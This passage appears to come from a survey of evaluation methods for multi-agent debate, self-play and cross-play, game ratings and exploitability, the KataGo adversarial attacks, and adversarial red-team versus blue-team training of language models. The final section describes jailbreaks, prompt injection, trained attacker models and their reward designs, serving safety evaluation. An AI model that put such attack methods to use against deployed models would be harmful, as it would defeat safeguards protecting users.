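Suppose discussion corrects a wrong agent with probability 0.3 and misleads a right one with probability 0.1. Discussion then raises accuracy only if it starts below 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy gain 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 points from corrections and lose 0.6 × 0.1 = 6 points from new mistakes, so they reach 66%. Agents that start at 90% gain 3 points and lose 9, so they fall to 84%. In both cases, further rounds bring them closer to 75%.

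A strong group starts with many more right agents than wrong ones, so discussion can harm it even if a wrong agent is three times as likely to be corrected as a right agent is to be misled.

This calculation also gives the accuracy of the average agent, not of the vote. If the agents that rose from 60% to 66% were still independent, a vote of five would be right 78% of the time. If discussion had made them unanimous every time, the vote would be right only 66% of the time, less than the 68.3% from voting before the discussion.

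The threshold fits a pattern that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. Across 62 sets of questions, debate tended to help more where the model was less accurate. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of first answers to hard questions, but there are also more mistakes to correct.

In real discussions the two probabilities probably vary, because an agent's choice is likely to depend on how many others agree with it. They also depend on what the agents can check. If an outside test rejected every change for the worse, the threshold would rise to 100% and discussion could only help.

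### What happens inside the discussions

Researchers measure what happens during a discussion as well as the final score, because two groups can reach the same score in different ways. In one group, no model may have changed its answer, while in the other, corrections and new mistakes may have cancelled out.

Wynn and colleagues recorded each time an agent changed its answer in groups of three. They formed ten groups from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, and tested them on common-sense questions, MMLU (an exam covering 57 subjects) and GSM8K problems. After two rounds of discussion, the vote was less accurate than before in all ten groups on common sense, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K.

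The largest fall was from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. The largest gain on MMLU was from 57.8% to 63.4%, in the group with one Llama, one Mistral and one GPT-4o-mini agent, but this was still well below the 82.6% that GPT-4o-mini scored alone. Each score is an average over five samples of 100 questions, with standard errors of about 1 to 4 points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

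In most groups, more agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than the other way round. An agent with the right answer was most likely to give it up when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues suspected that the models favored agreement over accuracy, so they added a prompt that promised a reward only for correct answers. The prompt didn't significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases they increased.

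Researchers who want to know how well agents judge arguments should divide each of these counts by the number of agents that could have made that change. In the earlier example with agents that are 90% accurate, right-to-wrong changes outnumber wrong-to-right ones by three to one, even though each wrong agent is three times as likely to change its answer. Changing an answer when outnumbered can also be reasonable. If an agent's peers are usually right, their disagreement is good evidence that it has made a mistake.

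#### Scoring a debate step by step

A final answer doesn't show where a discussion went wrong, so *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses logic puzzles that divide into steps. Each puzzle has four to nine characters. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The agents have to work out each character's role from the characters' claims.

In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. Olivia says that exactly one of the two is truthful. Rachel and Violet are both knights, so Olivia is a knave.

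Each agent first assigns a role to every character. The agents then discuss one character at a time, and each decides whether to change the role it assigned before they move on. If an agent assigns Olivia the right role but then changes its answer to agree with two agents that were wrong, the record shows exactly when the group lost the right answer and which arguments the agent had read.

According to Wu and colleagues, agents in a good debate respond to one another's arguments and consider minority views. They change their answers because of valid reasoning rather than the confidence or number of agents who disagree with them, and they correct mistakes that a vote on their first answers would have left in place.

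They report that model strength and group diversity mattered most, while discussion order and sharing confidence scores made little difference. Majority pressure made agents less likely to correct a mistake on their own, but successful groups could overturn a wrong consensus. The best predictor of improvement was whether agents followed valid reasoning.

Parts of the study's design make these effects hard to separate. To test larger groups, Wu and colleagues added the strongest agent as a fourth member, so any gain could come from that agent's ability rather than the group's size. A supervisor such as GPT-5 breaks tied votes on a character, which could also raise a weak group's score.

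#### Disagreement without a change of mind

The debaters in Wynn and colleagues' study often changed their answers too easily. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found nearly the opposite with much newer models. Groups of two or three debaters discussed 50 political and social questions. Some groups were copies of one model, some combined three versions of GPT-5.6, and some combined GPT-5.6 Terra with the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

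Before each reply, an agent was told to be friendly, neutral or hostile. It then stated how far it agreed with the argument it was answering and which option it now preferred. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies but only 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. An outside model that read the replies mostly confirmed these labels, so the hostile replies were in fact more critical.

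The agents hardly changed their own positions. An agent's final choice matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, and in two-member groups, agents switched options in only about 4% to 5% of turns. For the open models, Qian could also read the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, which barely changed even after a peer objected.

The agents sometimes became less sure of their reasons. After an objection, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its earlier statement dropped from agreeing completely to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases, although it kept the same conclusion.

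A transcript full of objections is therefore poor evidence that a debate has tested the agents' answers. If no agent changes its position, the final vote is the same as the first and the discussion has only used more compute. But Qian's questions have no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the agents were right to keep their positions. It also doesn't show that newer models are less likely to change their answers in general, since they might do so more readily on an arithmetic problem than on a political question.

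### Can better debates beat the vote?

The martingale theorem suggests fixing this by giving right answers more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first used the answer key to freeze each agent's answer as soon as it was right, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. Because the answer key isn't available in normal use, they then used the majority's answer instead.

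In one version of the debate, an agent keeps its answer if that answer matches the majority's. In another, it adopts the majority's answer 30% of the time. After two rounds, both versions scored about 76%, compared with 73% for ordinary debate and 77% for the simple vote. Making the debate more like a vote recovered most of the accuracy that discussion had lost.

#### More varied first answers

Agents can adopt a right answer only if one of them proposes it at the start or works it out during the discussion. Zhu and colleagues therefore have the model write ten candidate answers and then pick five that include as many different ones as possible. The share of questions with at least one right answer among the starting five rose from 79.2% to 91.0% with Qwen2.5 7B and from 74.2% to 90.3% with Llama 3.1 8B.

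Selecting varied candidate answers makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but it doesn't help agents recognise which one. It can even make the starting vote worse. If eight of ten candidates are right and two are wrong in different ways, five picked at random will include one wrong answer on average, while a varied selection of five will always include both.

Final accuracy rose much less than the ceiling did. Zhu and colleagues report eight scores for each model, two of them for single subjects within MMLU. Debates with varied answers scored about 1 point higher than a simple vote, averaged over all eight.

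Zhu and colleagues also found that debate improved accuracy more when the first answers were more varied. The correlations were weak, at 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama, and were statistically significant only because the study had 26,624 observations. Variety accounted for less than 1% of the differences in how much debate helped.

#### Stated confidence

If agents state how sure they are, others can give more weight to confident answers. In the example with counts of 3 to 2, suppose that right answers add 1.2 counts on average and wrong ones add 0.8. The agents' average belief in the right answer then rises from 60% to about 64% in one round. If the agents are most confident when they are wrong, so that the weights are reversed, it falls to about 56%. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer tends to rise if confident answers are more often right.

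Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so this condition may not hold without training. Zhu and colleagues trained their models to report confidence from 0 to 10. The reward for a right answer grows with the logarithm of the stated confidence, and the penalty for a wrong one becomes very large as confidence approaches certainty. An agent that is right 70% of the time therefore does best by reporting 70%. A second reward for correct answers taught the agents to use one another's confidence.

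The table shows the average percentage over the eight scores.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 69.9 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary debate | 69.1 | 66.5 |
| Vote without discussion | 72.6 | 68.1 |
| Debate with varied first answers | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| Varied answers, plus training to combine answers | 73.1 | 69.3 |
| Varied answers, plus training with confidence | 75.1 | 70.6 |

The best version beats the vote by about 2.5 points, but the comparison is uneven because the trained models had been trained on the same kinds of questions as most of the tests. The fairest comparison is with models that Zhu and colleagues trained to combine answers without the reward for honest confidence. Adding the reward raises scores by 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama, which suggests that it helps.

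The results are weaker evidence that the whole method justifies its extra computation. Five agents that each answer in five turns produce 25 answers, and the selection step needs five more candidates, while the vote uses only five answers. A vote over 30 answers might have done equally well.

This result is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that showing agents one another's confidence scores made little difference, because those agents had no training in how to report or use the scores.

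#### Training models to debate

Liu and colleagues argue that standard training prepares a model to solve problems alone but not to judge other people's solutions. They extend the martingale model so that an agent adds something from its own assessment of the arguments, as well as a count for each answer. Suppose that the agent with counts of 3 to 2 adds one extra count after examining the arguments and gives it to the right answer 80% of the time. Its average belief rises from 60% to 61.8%:

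(3 + 0.8 + 3) / (5 + 1 + 5) = 6.8 / 11 = 0.618

The gain shrinks in later rounds because the same extra count becomes a smaller part of a growing total. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike and the vote adds less. According to Liu and colleagues, this is why debate results often improve for a round or two and then get worse.

Their training method has a model write several solutions to a maths problem. It then shows the model two of these solutions, usually one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and rewards the model for reaching the correct answer after comparing them. The model learns to solve new problems and to judge existing solutions at the same time.

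The strongest results came from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four sets of maths problems. With standard training, five agents scored 54.2% with a vote and 53.6% after one round of debate. After training for debate, they scored 56.7% with a vote and 61.6% with debate. Debate went from 0.6 points worse than a vote to 4.9 points better, so agents can learn to get more from one another's arguments. The gain was smaller for the other two models, at 3.5 points with 4 billion parameters and 1.7 with 3 billion.

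However, the debate makes ten model calls and the vote makes five. Liu and colleagues also report votes of other sizes by the same trained model. On MATH500, a vote over four answers scored 88.4%, slightly more than the debate's 88.2%. On the three sets of competition problems, a vote over 32 answers beat the debate every time. Over all four sets, these votes averaged 65.0%, 3.4 points more than the debate.

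Whether 32 answers are too many for a fair comparison depends on which resource the evaluator counts. They take more than three times as many calls as the debate. But each debater also reads four other solutions, so by the earlier formula, a debate of this size can use as many tokens as 30 independent answers when the solutions are much longer than the question. In that case the two methods use nearly the same number of tokens, and the vote did better. A developer who pays mainly for the text that a model writes would need to compare the debate with a vote over about ten answers, which could score above or below 61.6%.

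## What does a good score in self-play fail to show?

A self-play score only measures how a player does with or against itself. Self-play can build skill, and it has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. It provides an opponent of suitable strength at every stage of training. It also needs no answer key, because the rules of a game determine who won, whereas training a model for peer debate takes problems with known answers because the reward depends on them.

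### The loop and its win rate

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, applied self-play to language models in a loop of four steps:

1. One model plays both sides of a game, and a prompt tells it which player it is on each turn.
2. The rules give the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both players 0 for a draw.
3. Training makes the winner's responses more likely and the loser's less likely.
4. The updated model plays itself again.

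Every improvement therefore strengthens the opponent as well, so the win rate stays near 50% for beginners and champions alike.

Liu and colleagues trained a model through self-play and had it play against its own version from 16 training steps earlier. It won 52.3% of the games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Another model, trained against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, went from winning no games against that opponent to winning 62.5%. The self-play model gained more on reasoning tests, although the win rates alone would suggest that the other model had learned far more.

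A model can steadily beat its recent versions in self-play without becoming better than its starting version. Suppose that each version beats the one 16 steps before it 52% of the time. If these small leads accumulate, the odds multiply, and after 384 steps the model will win (0.52 / 0.48)²⁴, or about 6.8, games for each one it loses to its starting version, a win rate of 87%. But each version may instead beat the one before it by losing the ability to beat an earlier one, and then the final version may be no better than the first.

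### Private conventions

In a cooperative game, a high self-play score shows that copies of an agent work well together, but it can be very misleading about how well the agent works with other partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9.

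Agents trained together in self-play settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1, because they can agree on any of them. An agent from a separate training run will probably settle on a different one. The table shows what an agent earns on average when paired with one it didn't train with.

| | Stranger chooses one of the nine | Stranger chooses the 0.9 lever |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses one of the nine** | 0.11 | 0 |
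| **Agent chooses the 0.9 lever** | 0 | 0.9 |

The 0.9 lever is the better choice if the stranger has more than about an 11% chance of choosing it too. That is a reasonable bet, because it is the only lever that differs from the rest. But an agent trained to maximise its self-play score might choose any lever except this one.

In theory, two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. If two separate runs each reach an equilibrium, one player's strategy from the first run and the other player's strategy from the second also form an equilibrium. The lever game, by contrast, has ten stable agreements, and two players who follow different ones earn nothing.

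### Cross-play

**Cross-play** tests agents with partners or opponents from separate training runs. The evaluator puts the results in a matrix, with a row for each first player and a column for each second player. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the cross-play score is the average of all the other cells.

Hu and colleagues did this for Hanabi, in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. For each of four training methods, they trained 12 agents that differed in random seed or network design. The maximum score in Hanabi is 25.

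| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The differences in the cross-play column don't show up in the self-play column. The agents had invented private codes. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

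Other-play, which Hu and colleagues propose, prevents many of these codes. During training, it relabels the card colours at random and separately for each partner, so "red" cannot become a secret signal. In the lever game, it shuffles the nine identical levers, which leaves the 0.9 lever as the only dependable choice. However, the method works only if the interchangeable features are known, and even then more than one solution may remain. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of a two-round lever game. After a successful first round, both players can repeat their choice or both can switch. The two policies score equally well under other-play, but a player that repeats will fail with one that switches.

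Cross-play scores also depend on how different the partners are, so partners from nearly identical training runs are a weak substitute for real strangers. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two programs. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program, although the self-play program had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed.

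#### Language models as strangers

Language models learn from much the same human writing, so they might be expected to share conventions. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can switch on a light as a free signal, or pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. (Either player can also end the game for a point or less.)

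If Bob interprets the light correctly with probability *p* and always guesses, signaling earns an average of 20*p* − 10 points. This beats the guaranteed 5 points from removing the wall only if *p* is above 75%. Nothing in the game indicates whether the light means "cat" or "dog", so strangers should remove the wall.

Most of the models that Hayler and colleagues tested used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro used it to mean "cat" and did well with copies of itself. But in one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini switched on the light for a cat and GPT-5.2 guessed "dog". Each had reasoned that its own reading was the natural one. Playing with a copy didn't always help. When GPT-5.2 learned that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of about 75%. Otherwise it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

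Greater ability did not reliably solve the problem. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. A shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the models consistently remove the wall. But developers would have to agree on such an instruction beforehand, and it made agents too cautious in games where partners could have built a convention as they played.

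#### Groups of strangers

Melting Pot extends this kind of test to groups. Under the protocol in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), developers train a focal population of agents, then test it with a background population of unfamiliar agents, usually with some familiar ones mixed in. The rules and surroundings are the same as in training, so a drop in the focal agents' score points to trouble with the unfamiliar agents.

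*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes the first version of Melting Pot, which had about 85 scenarios. The designers trained the background agents with reinforcement learning, which made it practical to create so many scenarios. As a result, the test covers only the kinds of unfamiliar agent that the designers thought to train.

### Ratings and cycles

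Competitive players usually receive an Elo rating, a single number that predicts results. If A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and B has *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

A lead of about 382 Elo points corresponds to winning 90% of games. If A is 382 points above B, and B is 382 points above C, A should beat C almost 99% of the time.

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Every player wins half its games overall, so all three get the same rating and Elo predicts even matches, even though each player loses 90% of its games against one of the others. No set of ratings could represent this cycle, because A would have to be rated above B, B above C and C above A. The earlier estimate of 87% for a self-play model against its starting version assumed that no such cycles exist.

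**Exploitability** measures a weakness that the equal ratings don't show. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the value of this game is 0, meaning each side averages 0 when both play as well as possible. Against a player that always fields A, the best reply is C, which scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so the exploitability of always fielding A is 0.8. A player can reduce its exploitability by randomizing its choice.

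| Strategy | Best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | C | 0.8 |
| A half the time, B and C a quarter each | C | 0.2 |
| A, B and C a third each | All do equally well | 0 |

In the second row, C earns 0.8 in the half of games against A and loses 0.8 in the quarter against B, which gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. An exploitability of zero means the strategy is part of an equilibrium among these three players, but a fourth player might still beat all three.

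*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the reason for measuring exploitability: tests against fixed opponents can reward an agent that exploits one opponent's flaws while having serious flaws of its own. A program can calculate the best reply to an agent exactly only in small games. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) calls exploitability the "gold-standard metric", but doesn't calculate it because that would require knowing the player's move in every position the opponent could reach. In large games, evaluators usually train an attacker instead. The attacker's winnings are a lower limit on exploitability, since a better attacker might win more.

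#### Nash averaging

Average win rates are also flawed because they depend on who else is in the tournament. If someone enters a second copy of C, the averages change even though no player has become better or worse. Player B's win rate rises to 63% because it now has two easy opponents, A's falls to 37%, and C's stays at 50%.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) to remove this effect. The method uses a second game, in which two people each choose a player from the tournament and receive that player's result against the other's choice. It finds this game's equilibrium mix of players and scores every player by its average result against that mix. If there are several equilibria, it uses the one that spreads the choices most evenly. In the example, the mix is a third A, a third B and a sixth for each copy of C. All the players score zero, as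 they did before C was copied.

The method can also compare agents across tasks instead of opponents. When Balduzzi and colleagues did this, humans tied with the best AI agents of the time.

Ignoring copies isn't always desirable, because ten similar tasks may be in a benchmark to reflect how often users need that ability. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports some counter-intuitive effects of discounting repeated tasks. If one player beats all the others, the equilibrium consists of that player alone, so Nash averaging ranks the rest only by how they do against it. The method also can't detect a weakness that no player in the tournament exploits. The tie between A, B and C is correct as a ranking, but a developer would still want the full table of results, which shows that each has a weakness.

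### The Go programs that lost to weak players

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program trained by self-play, plays far better than any human. Wang and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that it could still lose to an opponent using a simple trick. They trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but not the network's internal values.

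The attacker lets KataGo surround some of the attacker's stones with a ring-shaped group, then captures the whole ring because KataGo doesn't detect the danger to it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this attack won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move. With a win worth +1 and a loss −1, the attacker averaged 0.94, so KataGo's exploitability was close to the maximum of 1.

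More search was not a sufficient defence, since a stronger attacker could win even when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs. Yet amateurs can easily learn to defend against it. The attack probably never came up in KataGo's training because KataGo played only against itself.

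Tseng and colleagues tested three defences.

- **Training on examples of the attack.** From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The program learned to beat the original attacker. A new attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with a different trick, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more. Another won 56% against the May 2024 version with a larger ring, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
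- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all the attackers it had trained against in most games. A new attacker still won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move, after using less than 5% as much computation as the defender's training.
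- **A different kind of network.** The researchers trained a professional-level program on a vision transformer, in case the usual type of network was the cause. It lost to ring attacks too.

None of the defences stopped a new attacker, though they made attacks harder. For instance, attackers needed much more training to beat the program from the second experiment when it searched more positions. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be responsible, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning gives a player little reason to explore unusual positions. They ruled out one alternative explanation but didn't test this one directly. Their results date from June 2024, so networks trained since then may be less vulnerable.

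### Language models that learn from games

Developers mostly train language models on games to improve their reasoning elsewhere, which they can check on questions with known answers. In SPIRAL, Liu and colleagues used noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card game), and a simple trading game. After training on all three, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. The same model reached 39.7% when it was instead trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points.

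The researchers also tested the model against Gemini-2.0-Flash, which took no part in the self-play training. The trained model averaged a 59.5% win rate across six games, three of them new to it, while the untrained model averaged 18.7%. But the ordinary instruction-following version of the model averaged 57.6%, so much of the gain may come from learning to give valid moves and follow the rules. In Pig Dice, one of the unfamiliar games, the untrained model won 0.2% of the time and every other version won at least 97%.

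Self-play also produced a degenerate strategy that Liu and colleagues call "thinking collapse". Within 100 to 200 training steps, a model trained with the basic method stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its move, such as "bet". Its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. The researchers prevented this by keeping a running average of the results for each game and side and subtracting it from each new result. If the first player in a game averages +0.4, for example, a win from that side counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4, so the model gets no credit for moving first.

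This correction became unstable with more games. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write 26 new games and added them to the three from SPIRAL. With SPIRAL's method, scores on reasoning tests peaked early, then were well below their starting point for most of the training. Calculating the average in a way that shares information between similar games worked better.

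Li and colleagues also separated the effect of self-play from that of imitating a stronger model. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 reasoning tests.

| Training | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating a larger model on ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8 |
| Imitating it on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitating it on the larger set of games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

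Most of the improvement came from imitation, and ordinary problems worked nearly as well as games. Self-play added 2.4 points here and between 0.3 and 2.8 points across four models. On one of them, Mistral-Nemo, imitation on ordinary problems beat the whole game-based method, 53.7% to 48.8%. So self-play can improve reasoning, but comparing the result with the untrained model greatly exaggerates its contribution. One reason to expect modest transfer, given in *Stratagem* (2026), is that a reward for winning doesn't distinguish reasoning that is useful elsewhere from tricks that only help in the game.

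*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative game Hanabi, then tested it on a harder game of each kind. In the competitive games, the model played against a search program or an equilibrium player. Playing these outside opponents is a real test, but it doesn't measure exploitability. In matching pennies, for instance, a player that always shows heads breaks even on average against the equilibrium player, although an opponent who expected heads would beat it every time.

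Yuan and colleagues reported only the self-play score for Hanabi. The 22.9% improvement on the harder version could reflect better cooperation or a better private code, and only cross-play could distinguish the two. They also tested the model in systems where several agents solve problems together. Its score on 30 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by 10 points, or three more correct answers.

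Yuan and colleagues found that self-play still had an advantage over training against a fixed expert. In noughts and crosses, the model trained against a fixed opponent scored 88.0 when it moved first, compared with 75.3 for the self-play model. In the unfamiliar game Connect Four, it scored 20.4, compared with 30.7 for the self-play model. The model trained against a fixed poker opponent scored zero in every other game, possibly because it could no longer produce valid moves.

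In another kind of self-play, one model writes problems for another to solve. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the first model writes short programs and the second predicts their output. When the researchers stopped filtering the problems that entered the training data, training collapsed irreversibly, whatever reward they used.

### Checks for a self-play result

Developers should choose the checks for a reported self-play result based on what the result is meant to show. The same checks apply when the players are attackers and defenders or opposing debaters.

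- **For progress,** keep several old versions and test the final one against all of them, as well as against outside opponents that had no part in training or in choosing the final version. A full table of results will show cycles that a rating hides.
- **For cooperation,** report cross-play separately from self-play, with partners from other developers or human players where possible. If the agents will only ever work with their own copies, the self-play score may be enough.
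- **For resistance to attack,** freeze the final version and train new attackers against it from several starting points. Report how much computation they used and how their success changed with more, because a failed attack is only reassuring if the attacker had a serious budget.
- **For reasoning outside the game,** use questions with known answers and compare self-play with the same amount of ordinary training, starting from the same model.
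- **For degenerate strategies,** read a sample of games from throughout training and track simple signs such as response length and the share of invalid moves. In SPIRAL, the length of the responses would have revealed the collapse even if nobody had run a reasoning test.

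## What does a contest between a red team and a blue team measure?

When a red team attacks a language model and a blue team defends it, one common failure is a **jailbreak**, in which the model helps with a harmful request it should refuse. Another is a **prompt injection**, in which the model follows instructions from someone with no right to give them, such as a stranger whose email it is reading for its user.

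The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Some evaluators instead count a goal as reached if any of several attempts works, which gives a much higher figure. For example, an attack that works 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

### Two reasons for the same fall

Suppose a developer trains an attacker and a defender against each other, and the attacker's success rate falls from 40% to 10%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

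| | Defence improves: early defender | Defence improves: late defender | Attacker weakens: early defender | Attacker weakens: late defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early attacker** | 40% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| **Late attacker** | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

During training, the developer sees only the early attacker against the early defender and the late attacker against the late defender, and cannot tell from these results whether the defence has improved or the attacker has weakened. The remaining cells show which has happened. If the defence has improved, the early attacker does much worse against the late defender. If the attacker has weakened, the early attacker still succeeds 40% of the time against the late defender, which is no safer than before.

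Attackers do weaken in practice. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model as both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker refused to write an attack about 25% of the time, probably because the model's earlier safety training carried over into the attacking role. The Qwen2.5 models almost never refused. If a quarter of the attempts are refusals, an attack success rate of 40% drops to 30% without any change in the defence.

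The same defender can also look safe or unsafe depending on the attacker. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, tested several attackers against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded on 13.5% of the requests, and an ordinary Qwen2.5 14B model succeeded on 60.0%. After training as an attacker, the Qwen model succeeded on 91.0%.

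In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an automated red-teaming agent built at OpenAI. In a smaller experiment with the same kind of training, they tested successive versions of the attacker against successive versions of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every version of the defender, which is good evidence that the attackers had not weakened.

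Even a full table covers only the attackers in it. Evaluators should add attackers that had no part in the training, because exploitability depends on the best possible attack, not on the attacks that one program found.

### Variety and harmless requests

An attacker can have a high success rate and still find few flaws. If it breaks into a login function a hundred times with an empty password, it has found one flaw, and fixing that flaw will bring its success rate to zero.

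One measure of variety is the effective number of tactics. If *pᵢ* is the share of attacks that use tactic *i*, then

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, and effective number = 2^*H*

An attacker that uses four tactics equally often has an effective number of 4. If it uses one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the effective number drops to about 1.2.

Evaluators also need to count how often the defender refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. Liu and colleagues tested a rival defence on Llama 3.1 8B that reduced the success rate of Do Anything Now, a collection of real jailbreak prompts, from 54% to 1%. But the protected model answered only one of the 250 harmless, dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, while the original model had answered 231.

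### What each side earns

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker receives a plain request, either harmful or harmless, and rewrites it to make it harder to judge. The defender replies, and a separate classifier labels the request and the reply. The defender gains for a harmless reply and loses for a harmful one. It also gains by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses by doing the reverse. The attacker's rewards are the opposite, so it can score by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. Both sides also get smaller rewards for using the right format, and the attacker gets one for keeping the request's original intent.

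Liu and colleagues prove that if the underlying zero-sum game reaches an equilibrium, all the defender's replies are safe. Suppose one request produced an unsafe reply, for which the defender loses a point. The attacker could send that request every time, and the defender would average −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would have a reason to change its strategy and the game would not be at an equilibrium. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. Also, a reply counts as safe if the model that assigns the rewards classifies it as safe, and that model can make mistakes.

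GPT-Red plays against several defenders that train at the same time, and it can try out attacks on a defender before submitting one. It earns a reward if the submitted attack achieves its goal within the rules, for example by changing only the one document that an outsider could have changed. The defender is typically rewarded for finishing its user's task as well as for resisting the attack. These rewards aren't strictly zero-sum, since the attacker gains nothing when a defender ignores the attack but fails at its task. For jailbreaks, the attacker tries to raise the reply's harmfulness score, and the defender tries to lower it.

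Bullwinkel and colleagues call their method AdvGRPO. It uses separate models for the two sides and updates them in turn. GPT-4.1 rates each reply from 0 to 10 for relevance to the harmful goal, harmful content and detail, and the attacker earns

relevance × (harm + detail) / 200

A reply with ratings of 8, 6 and 4 earns the attacker 8 × (6 + 4) / 200 = 0.4, and the defender gets the remaining 0.6. The attacker also earns points for prompts that are coherent, keep to the goal and follow an assigned strategy. On ordinary requests, the defender earns relevance × detail / 100, so a defender that refuses everything scores poorly on them. The attack score measures harm only roughly, because a fully relevant and detailed reply with no harmful content would still earn the attacker 0.5. For the final tests, the researchers used the classifiers recommended for each benchmark.

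### Does training both sides help?

The natural baseline is a defender that trains alone. Liu and colleagues tested this baseline with several models, and the table shows their results for Qwen2.5 14B, in percent. Training for both trained versions also included ordinary conversations.

| | Original model | Defender trained alone | Trained with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
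| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Successful attacks, Do Anything Now | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 95.6 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| Replies preferred to GPT-4o's (AlpacaEval 2) | 36.9 | 35.5 | 38.1 |
| Prompts with all instructions followed (IFEval) | 80.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 |

Training with an attacker helped most on WildJailbreak, which is also the source of the plain requests used in training. On Do Anything Now, training with an attacker had no advantage over training without one for any of the four standard models.

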